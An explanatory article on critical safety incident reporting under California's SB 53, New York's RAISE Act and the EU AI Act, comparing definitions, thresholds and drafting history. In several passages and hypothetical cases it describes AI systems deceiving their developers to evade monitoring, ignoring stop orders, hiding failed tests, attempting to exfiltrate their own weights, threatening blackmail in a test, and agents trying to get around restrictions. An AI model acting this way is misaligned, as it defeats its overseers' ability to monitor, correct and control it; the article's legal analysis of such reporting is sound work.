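# Critical Safety Incident Reporting under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

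## The three laws and the companies they bind

Critical safety incident reporting is the legal duty of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models to tell a government office when a model causes serious harm or behaves in certain dangerous ways. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has imposed this duty since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) imposes a similar one from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the duty is part of the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, and a separate Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet it. All three duties apply to developers of large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A business that only buys an AI product has no duty to report under these provisions.

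### Why a government would want the reports

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model on its own servers, and the model gets around its restrictions and breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital's technicians see the intrusion but may never learn that software carried it out, let alone whose. The developer has the records of the model's instructions, the commands it issued and whether any monitoring system raised an alarm. Few people outside the company may know that the model exists.

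California's lawmakers gave a version of this reasoning in the preamble to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). They found that large developers had begun publishing safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, and that officials need prompt reports of incidents to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York copied most of this preamble into the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form, but shortened that phrase to "monitor effectively". The change has no legal effect because a preamble imposes no duties, but it does suggest a more modest idea of what the reports are for.

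A state's other ways to find out what a model did are weaker. New York has set up a centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models independently, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that its scientists can study only what the companies disclose publicly. Employees can also speak up, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has no such protection, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. New York therefore depends more on the companies' own reports, and so on the companies noticing incidents and being candid about them.

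### How the laws came about

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener carried SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53. It would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them. He then convened a panel of scholars, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended a system for reporting adverse events, among other measures.

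Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the panel's recommendations into law, but lawmakers narrowed it to meet opponents' objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the concessions. Lawmakers removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine to a tenth of its earlier size. Most important for incident reporting, they limited some categories of incident to events that actually result in harm. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry bodies, opposed it, though the staff cautioned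 that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which covered developers based on how much they spent on computing. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original bill counted a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also counted cheaper models made by "knowledge distillation", or training a small model on the output of a big one until it performs about as well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, shortly after a White House executive order against state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes it as the first major state AI law to pass despite that order.

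Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to rewrite it through a second bill, known in New York as a "chapter amendment". According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and cleared the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It replaced the original article with a text that follows SB 53 clause by clause for long stretches. Government Technology reported that Hochul's stated aim was "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The New York law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (SB 1047 had also used 72 hours), and a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, here called the DFS office, receives the reports and can write rules.

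The EU AI Act began as product-safety legislation, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had shown that one model could serve thousands of uses. They adopted the Act in 2024 and left much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive versions, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

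### Who has to report

The three regimes cover overlapping but different sets of companies.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models above 10^26 training operations | The same | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who must report an incident | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer, for models with a New York connection | Every provider of such a model on the EU market |
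| Who risks a fine for failing to | Only developers with revenue above $500 million | Only developers with revenue above $500 million | Every such provider |
| Duty applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

An "operation" here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total roughly measures the computing used to train a model. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. Under the state laws, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model", and a company that has trained or begun to train one is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties, such as publishing a safety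 framework.

The incident reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to all frontier developers, not only large ones. The reporting clause in both laws begins with "a frontier developer", without the word "large". Morrison Foerster says the New York duty holds "regardless of annual revenue", and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* also lists incident reporting among the duties of frontier developers generally. Other published summaries differ. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the whole New York law, including the 72-hour duty, as applying to companies above $500 million, and Mondaq's article predicted that start-ups would fall outside the law under both the old and new definitions. The confusion is understandable because most of the other duties, and the fines, apply only to large developers.

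Small frontier developers must report critical safety incidents in both California and New York, but neither state's law provides a civil penalty if they fail to. A start-up could be in this position after spending more than a billion dollars on a training run above the compute threshold, if it earned only $40 million in its first year of sales. California's law does give small developers some other incentive to report, because they may not punish an employee in a risk role for telling the Attorney General about a violation. The gap probably affects few companies today, because few can afford a run of that size without large revenues or a rich parent, and a parent's revenue counts toward the company's total. It may affect more as computing gets cheaper.

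The computing threshold can also be hard to apply. Both states count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the developer applies, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it months after release. The status of a model still in training is less clear. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it must report only incidents that concern its "frontier models", and the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. Read literally, this excludes a model that misbehaves halfway through its first run. A regulator could fairly answer that this reading defeats the purpose of the law, and SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally, but the wording leaves room for dispute.

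Distilled models are a clearer omission. New York's original bill named them but the amended one does not, so a small, capable model trained on a frontier model's output falls outside both state laws unless its own training passes the threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's preamble that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. For now, SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it.

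The RAISE Act applies to a frontier model if any part of its development, deployment or operation happens in New York, which should cover every model that New Yorkers can use online. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may therefore apply to developers outside California. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

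The European threshold is ten times lower, and crossing it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's officials cannot designate models this way. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The AI Act attaches its duties to providers who place a model on the EU market, so it is hard to apply to a model that a company uses only in-house. The state laws apply whether or not the developer has released the model, and the reporting forms they prescribe include a question about whether the incident arose from internal use.

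### The European duty and the voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. Providers must report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. These duties are legally binding whether or not a company signs a voluntary commitment, although people often describe the European rules as voluntary.

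The Code of Practice is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods, such as two days when an incident affects critical infrastructure, and a provider that follows the chapter can use this as evidence that it complies with Article 55. Providers may also show compliance by other suitable methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A provider that does so has to persuade the Commission that its method is adequate, and the Commission indicated in its July 2025 guidelines that such providers could expect more requests for information.

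The Commission's list of signatories, published at the start of August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It included no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter contains the incident reporting commitment, so xAI has the same reporting commitment as a full signatory. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta must still report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it has not committed to the Code's timetable. If it reported in a week what a signatory would report in two days, the dispute would be over what counts as "undue" delay under the Act.

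### When each duty begins to bite

The European duty is the oldest of the three and has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall began only on 2 August 2026, so for the first year no one could enforce the law against a provider that hid a serious incident. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

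Of the two state reporting duties, only California's was in force during 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does an Illinois statute, SB 315, which The Paypers describes as similar, with independent audits added.

Unlike California, New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the DFS Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, and to pay a share of the office's running costs, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's trading names and addresses, its principal owners and three contacts for officials, and the company must renew it at least every two years. By November 2026 the state had opened an online portal for these filings and told large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to register by 1 January. The office will publish a list of the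 developers that have filed.

Large developers must register in New York, so the state's officials will at least know whom to contact when something goes wrong at one. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but need not register. Neither state has an obvious way of learning who they are, because outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing went into a model. The California Legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it requires the Department of Technology to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company is covered when it reviews the definitions.

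## What California and New York count as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer has to report an event only if it fits the definition of a "critical safety incident". The definition is the same in both states and takes up fewer than a hundred words. In the text that the California Legislature enacted, any of these events qualifies:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury
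- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, if the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception category covers events that have caused no harm. Tampering with weights and loss of control count only if they cause a death or an injury. Property damage alone can qualify only under the catastrophic risk category, where the threshold is $1 billion.

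### Catastrophic risk

Two of the categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower in these laws than in ordinary speech. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. All of the harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing one of these things:

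- giving someone expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

An incident that kills 30 people and seriously injures another 25 would meet the threshold, because the text seems to count deaths and serious injuries together. One that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property would not, because nothing in the text allows casualties and property damage to be combined. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares, including the developer's own, does not count.

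The list of conduct excludes more incidents than the numerical thresholds do. Misusing a model to build one of the listed weapons can create a catastrophic risk. But if someone uses a model to plan an attack with ordinary explosives and kills 60 people, the definition probably does not apply, because the weapon is not on the list and a person, not the model, did the killing. The definition probably also excludes a break-in by a hacker who directs a model step by step, because the cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

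The law also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that recites a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, but the exception would not apply just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The other two exceptions are for lawful activity of the federal government and for harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

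A catastrophic risk is only a possibility, so something more must happen before a company has to report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The phrase most naturally means that the feared outcome has occurred, with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses. But it could also mean any harm from an incident of the dangerous type, even one that fell short of those numbers. Suppose a model with no human supervision attacks a payments company and destroys $300 million of property before engineers cut it off. The developer would have to report the attack under this category only on the looser reading.

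The looser reading has some support, since the drafters wrote "harm" without repeating the thresholds and SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally. But the definition refers to a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and it is odd to say that such a risk has come true when neither has occurred. A company's lawyers would probably choose the stricter reading, and it is hard to call them wrong until a court or an amendment settles the question. The dispute matters mostly for property damage, because an attack that injured even one person could qualify as loss of control instead.

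The word "foreseeable" raises a smaller problem. Read literally, it would exempt a company from reporting a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, because such a disaster is not the materialisation of a foreseeable risk. A developer seems unlikely to make that argument after 60 people have died, but officials might well want to hear about unpredicted disasters first.

### Stolen weights and loss of control

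The weights category concerns the model itself, not the service built on it. An intruder who copies the weight files has gained access to the weights, but someone who uses a chatbot with a customer's stolen password has not. An employee who, without permission, retrains the model to remove its safeguards also falls within the category. Any bodily injury to one person is enough, whereas the catastrophic risk definition counts only serious injuries.

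Linking the theft to an injury is difficult. A thief who takes weights in March might use them in November to help someone make a poison, and the developer may never learn that the poisoner used its model. The law sets no limit on how long the chain of causes may be, but it does not require the developer to investigate whether a theft led to an injury. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies to monitor for unauthorised access to weights, whether or not it leads to injury. This is sensible, because a company that missed the theft would struggle to recognise a resulting injury.

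Neither state defines "loss of control". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest to explaining it in their analysis for the September 2025 hearing, which described it as scenarios in which models operate in harmful ways without a human overseer's direct control. The staff evidently meant more than a wrong answer, because they listed loss of control separately from "reliability issues" such as false statements. Without that distinction, their description would cover nearly every chatbot conversation that ends badly, since no employee supervises those. An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) that keeps operating factory equipment after its operators have ordered it to stop is a clear example, if a worker is injured.

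Property damage, however large, does not make a loss of control reportable unless the event also qualifies as a materialised catastrophic risk. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) includes "loss of property" under loss of control, but those words are not in the enacted text of either law.

### Deceiving the developer

The deception category is the longest of the four because it sets conditions on the model's behavior instead of requiring that someone be harmed. One condition is that the deception must be aimed at the frontier developer. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, the model tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and told the worker that it was a vision-impaired human. The September staff analysis includes this episode among its examples of models evading oversight, but it would not be reportable under SB 53 because the model misled the worker,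 not OpenAI. A model that misled a customer's security team would fall outside the category for the same reason, unless it was also evading the developer's own monitoring.

The deception must also serve to subvert controls or monitoring. Engineers cannot inspect a model's purpose directly, so they have to infer it from evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or a pattern of taking a forbidden action only when logging is off. A false log entry is weak evidence by itself, because models often state falsehoods by mistake. An agent that openly ignores an instruction to stop has not used a deceptive technique, so the company need not report it unless someone is harmed.

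The exception for evaluations keeps routine safety research out of the reports. Developers test for deception by creating situations meant to elicit it. The staff analysis describes one in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated an intent to blackmail him. If developers had to report every such result, those that tested most would file the most reports, which would discourage testing. But the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it should not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of, say, its programming skill.

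The last condition is that the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, but the law does not say what the increase is measured against. For large frontier developers, a natural baseline is the safety framework they must publish, which describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If a company's published case for using a powerful model relies on monitoring, then evidence that the model can defeat the monitoring shows that the risk is higher by the company's own reasoning. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so an official reviewing their decisions would have less to compare them with.

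### New York's copy of the definition

The amended RAISE Act copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident word for word, except that the New York State Senate's print of S. 8828 changes the numbering and writes out "fifty" and "one billion dollars". Gluck also calls the definitions identical, but says New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. The RAISE Act had that requirement when the legislature first passed it, but the amendment removed it.

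The provisions surrounding the definition differ between the two states in ways that could lead to different results. Courts must construe SB 53 liberally, but the RAISE Act has no such instruction, so the looser reading of "materialization" has less support in New York. New York's reporting duty also begins when a developer has facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whereas California's begins on discovery. A company may therefore have to report in New York while it is still debating internally whether the event qualifies.

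The most important difference may be who can fix a flawed definition. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, can issue regulations only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules. The Department of Technology's annual review of definitions does not cover "critical safety incident", so any change to that term has to start in the legislature. New York's DFS office could explain by rule what "loss of control" means, and it can consider additional reporting requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency. It is less certain whether it could also require reports of events outside the definition. The statute's examples of additional requirements include information after a critical safety incident, which suggests follow-up more than a new class of incident, but the list of examples is expressly incomplete.

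### How the definition became narrower

Earlier drafts in both states would have covered more incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as it stood on 8 July. The definition had its final wording by 5 September. New York's first version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the term "safety incident" and tied it to "critical harm", a concept similar to catastrophic risk.

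| | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Reportable in every case | Only if death or bodily injury results | If it provides demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death or bodily injury | Behaviour that no user requested, or critical failure of controls, with the same evidence |
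| Deception of the developer | Any instance outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate category |
| Scale of mass harm | More than 100 people or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | At least 100 people or at least $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks within the mass-harm definition | Those a model conducts or assists | Those without meaningful human oversight | Those without meaningful human intervention |

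New York's first version covered near misses most broadly, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. It also covered the inadvertent release or "escape" of model weights and the unauthorised use of a model. Each counted only with demonstrable evidence of increased risk, so harmless unauthorised use would not have counted.

Some changes broadened the definitions and others narrowed them. Both states lowered their casualty thresholds. Under New York's first version, a developer's activities counted as a cause of harm inflicted by another person only if they were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. An earlier State Senate print had required only that the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The amendment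 removed the first version's test without replacing it, which Gluck reads as a broadening. California's July draft allowed the deaths or losses to come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text kept only the single incident. Counted together, enough linked attacks that each injured two people could have met even the older, higher casualty threshold, but under the enacted law a developer can argue that each attack is a separate incident.

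The official reason California narrowed its definition, to meet opponents' objections, does little to explain why a theft of weights that harms no one should go unreported. One possible justification is that the July draft could have overwhelmed the office receiving the reports, which had never handled them before. The draft covered any "unauthorized access" to weights, which might include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and any deception outside a test, which might include a coding agent caught misreporting its work to a monitor.

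That is a good argument for a filter, but the filter did not have to require a victim. The drafters had already limited the deception category to episodes that demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and they could have applied the same test to stolen weights. It would have excluded an engineer who opened the wrong folder but covered a foreign intelligence service with a complete copy of a frontier model. The staff's summary of the bill's purpose, to ensure that "severe or high-risk events" are tracked, did not change between July and September. But in September, deception was the only high-risk event that developers still had to report even when there was no victim.

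The change also fits poorly with the bill's origins. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and both staff analyses quote a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. Collecting reports of near misses is one of the easier ways to get such evidence. In the drafters' defense, a bill that failed, as SB 1047 had, would have produced none.

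In New York, Hochul's memorandum on signing the bill in December 2025, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of some of the original wording. "Unauthorized use of a frontier model" is vague even with the evidence requirement attached, and a company could reasonably wonder how many breaches of its terms of service would qualify. But Hochul's other aim, a common standard with California, explains the final wording better, since the theft of weights is a specific event and the amended law leaves "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" undefined. A developer can now use one internal procedure to identify incidents for both states, but New York's definition also misses any event that California's misses. The result is far from the memo that Assemblymember Alex Bores released when he introduced the bill.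 According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the memo named four things that laboratories need to do, including disclosing major security incidents.

### Four invented cases

Suppose an intruder copies the complete weights of a frontier model, and nobody has yet been harmed. The developer does not have to report the theft in either state, because the weights category requires death or bodily injury, no harm has materialised, and the model itself has deceived nobody. If the thief later uses the copy to injure someone and the developer finds out, the theft becomes reportable, but by then the thief may have passed the weights on to others. California's July draft would have required the developer to report the theft itself. New York's original version would probably have required this too if the model was dangerous enough, though a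 developer could have argued about whether the theft proved any increased risk.

California's officials might still hear about it from an employee. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover warnings of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. That part of the law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, has its own definition of critical safety incident, which includes a theft of weights that leads to any damage to property. This wider definition only helps determine which employees have protection, by describing the risks they work on, and doesn't change what the company must report. The difference may be left over from late changes to the bill.

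In the next case, a criminal uses a frontier model to break into the control systems of a regional power grid and cuts the supply for two days, injuring no one but causing $200 million in losses. This is not reportable either. The losses are a fifth of the threshold, and some of them, such as lost sales, may not be "damage to, or loss of, property". More importantly, a human directed the attack. If the losses had been $2 billion, the developer could still argue that the model only assisted and that the cyberattack clause therefore does not apply. That argument would be weaker if the criminal had typed one instruction and left the model to do the rest, because that is hardly meaningful oversight.

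The criminal got around the model's safeguards, but the model itself was not "evading the control of its frontier developer", because it did what its user wanted. A death would not necessarily make the attack reportable. If a patient died because a hospital's generator failed during the blackout, the developer would have to report the blackout only if the attack involved tampering with weights or a loss of control. SB 53's preamble names "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as one of the dangers that prompted the law, yet this sort of hacking can cause any amount of damage without counting as a critical safety incident.

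The older drafts do only somewhat better. California's July version counted cyberattacks that a model assisted in, so it would have covered the $2 billion blackout, but the $200 million one would still have been too small. New York's first version set no minimum loss for a near miss, and an attack of this kind is decent evidence that a worse one is possible. But its definition of critical harm also required the model to act without meaningful human intervention, so the developer could also have argued that the attack didn't qualify.

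Now suppose that one user dies after following a model's advice to double the dose of a heart medicine. None of the categories fits. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and bad medical advice is not on the list of conduct. The closest category is loss of control, and the user's family might argue that a model is out of control when it contradicts its developer's safety instructions. The committee staff's distinction between loss of control and unreliability weighs against that argument. So does ordinary usage, since the model was doing what it was built to do, but doing it badly. Even if the same error killed 60 users over a year, it would probably not be a critical safety incident, because the deaths would not come from a single incident involving any of the listed conduct. The earlier drafts would not have covered it either. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were not meant to deal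 with dangerous consumer products, and both leave duties under other laws in place.

In the last case, a developer's own engineers use a frontier model for everyday programming, and an internal review finds that it has been hiding some of its actions from the company's monitoring software. No harm has followed. The deception category might apply, because the model deceived its developer by evading the developer's own monitoring, and nobody was running an evaluation. Reporting would also depend on whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and that depends on what the model hid. If it concealed failed tests so that its work would pass review, the developer can plausibly say that this has nothing to do with weapons or mass casualties. If it concealed an attempt to copy its weights to an outside server, the case for reporting is strong, because evading the developer's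 control is on the list of catastrophic conduct.

Many real episodes will fall between these two examples, and reasonable engineers could disagree about whether they increased the risk. A model that fakes test results has shown it can get past the monitor, which the company may rely on to catch something worse. California's July draft would have avoided this disagreement by making both episodes reportable. The enacted law leaves the initial judgment to the developer, which has an interest in finding that the risk did not increase. Officials will see the evidence only if the developer decides that it did.

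## What the European Union counts as a serious incident

In the European Union, one death can be enough to make an incident reportable. The EU AI Act calls a reportable event a "serious incident", and its definition has no equivalent of California's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

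- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list includes only harms and breaches of law that have already occurred, so it does not cover a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone.

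### The four kinds of harm

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these words are vague or undefined, and industry has criticised them for it. The fullest official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for consultation in September 2025. The draft covers a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. But both duties use the same definition, so the draft is the best evidence of how the Commission understands it.

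Serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, hospitalization and even temporary impairment of a bodily function. It also includes serious psychological disease that keeps someone from significant life activities. This could matter for chatbots that people confide in for months.

The infrastructure category covers only irreversible disruption. The European Commission's examples include physical infrastructure that must be rebuilt, essential records that cannot be restored, and a power substation that takes years to replace. Judging by these examples, a blackout that engineers repair in two days would not qualify, however many people lost power. It may take time to learn whether damage is permanent, so the Commission wants a provider that is still unsure at its two-day deadline to file an initial report.

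The fundamental rights category does not include the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover a single unlawful disclosure of one person's data. The Commission's draft limits it to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission argues that without a filter, authorities would receive reports that need no action from them. The limit is sensible policy, but its only support in the Act's text is the word "serious" in the defined term "serious incident", and a court might not read "large scale" into that.

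The draft's test for property is whether the damage leaves an item unfit for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A ruined laptop could meet that test, although the Commission says in a footnote that scale and monetary value should generally count too. Even with the footnote, the threshold is far lower than California's. Whether environmental harm is serious depends on factors such as how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible.

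### Cause and suspicion

"Indirectly" means that a human decision can come between the AI and the harm. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical scan, and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment. The draft's general test is whether the harm would have occurred, in the form it took, without the incident. The draft excludes harm from a user's wrong and unexpected use, but includes harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This exclusion is narrower for a general-purpose model than for a tool with one job, because nearly any question is within a chatbot's purpose, and a developer that tests its model for hacking ability can hardly call hacking unforeseeable.

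Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to report a harm if they "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model contributed to it. They do not need proof of the model's role, but the harm must already have happened, so a company that only fears its model will kill someone does not have to report. New York's "reasonable belief" standard applies instead to whether an incident has occurred at all.

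Signatories also agree to look for incidents outside their own records, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. This is probably the more useful commitment for identifying deaths, because a developer's logs rarely show what a user did after closing the chat.

### Models and systems

The definition in Article 3(49) covers incidents "of an AI system", but the reporting duty for frontier companies, in Article 55, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around one, with an interface and perhaps tools. If a start-up builds a medical assistant on a model rented from a large developer, and the assistant gives fatal advice, the developer could say that the malfunction was in the start-up's system.

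The European Commission acknowledges in its draft that the Act defines "serious incident" only for systems. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model that leads to one of the four harms as a serious incident. This reading is reasonable, because otherwise the reporting duty in Article 55 would apply to almost nothing. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own reading in the meantime.

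The model's provider may never hear of the death, so under the Code, providers that have signed it tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents to the provider.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the incidents for which the Code sets a deadline come directly from the Act. The exception is "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. Signatories must report such a breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The European Commission's glossary to the chapter defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. California's legislators removed a similar provision from SB 53 in the summer of 2025.

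It is less clear whose systems must be breached. The Code covers breaches that the "involvement" of the provider's model led to. This wording fits an attack by the model on someone else's network. It fits a theft of weights less well, because the model is what was stolen, but the Code expressly mentions exfiltration, so theft counts too. The European Commission's guidelines instead refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which fits theft well but an attack on someone else's network less well. Both texts list "cyberattacks" without specifying the attacker or the target.

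A voluntary code cannot by itself widen a statutory definition, and under this code's glossary, any definition in Article 3 of the Act prevails. A signatory that wanted to keep a theft quiet could therefore argue that its commitment covers only "serious incidents" and that a harmless breach is not one. The argument would be weak, because the signatory had agreed to a five-day deadline for exactly this event.

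The European Commission has a better argument, which does not depend on the Code. According to the guidelines, the AI Office considers that the Act's own duty to report serious incidents covers serious cybersecurity breaches, because these affect two other duties in Article 55: to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and to keep the model secure. If that is right, even a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must report stolen weights. The weakness is that the Act's definition of "serious incident" applies throughout the Act and does not list cybersecurity breaches. A duty to keep a model secure is also different from a duty to report a breach. On the other hand, a stolen frontier model with nobody maintaining its safeguards is a clear systemic risk, and a provider that hid the theft would struggle to show that it was mitigating that risk.

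The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. This could extend the Code beyond its signatories, but an implementing act sets out how a law applies and cannot change the law's definitions.

Near misses remain outside. Signatories pass on data about them only when it appears connected to a serious incident that they are already reporting.

A case from 2026 shows how unclear the boundary is. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a little-used German site for software developers, to exchange messages. *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*, from the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that outside investigators had counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit the site's security flaws. The Commission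 confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nobody has specified which obligation the company filed it under. TNW points out that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applied. The attempts to exploit the site might count as a cyberattack, but it would be hard to call a flood of edits on a dormant wiki a serious one. OpenAI may have reported as a precaution, or because the story was already public.

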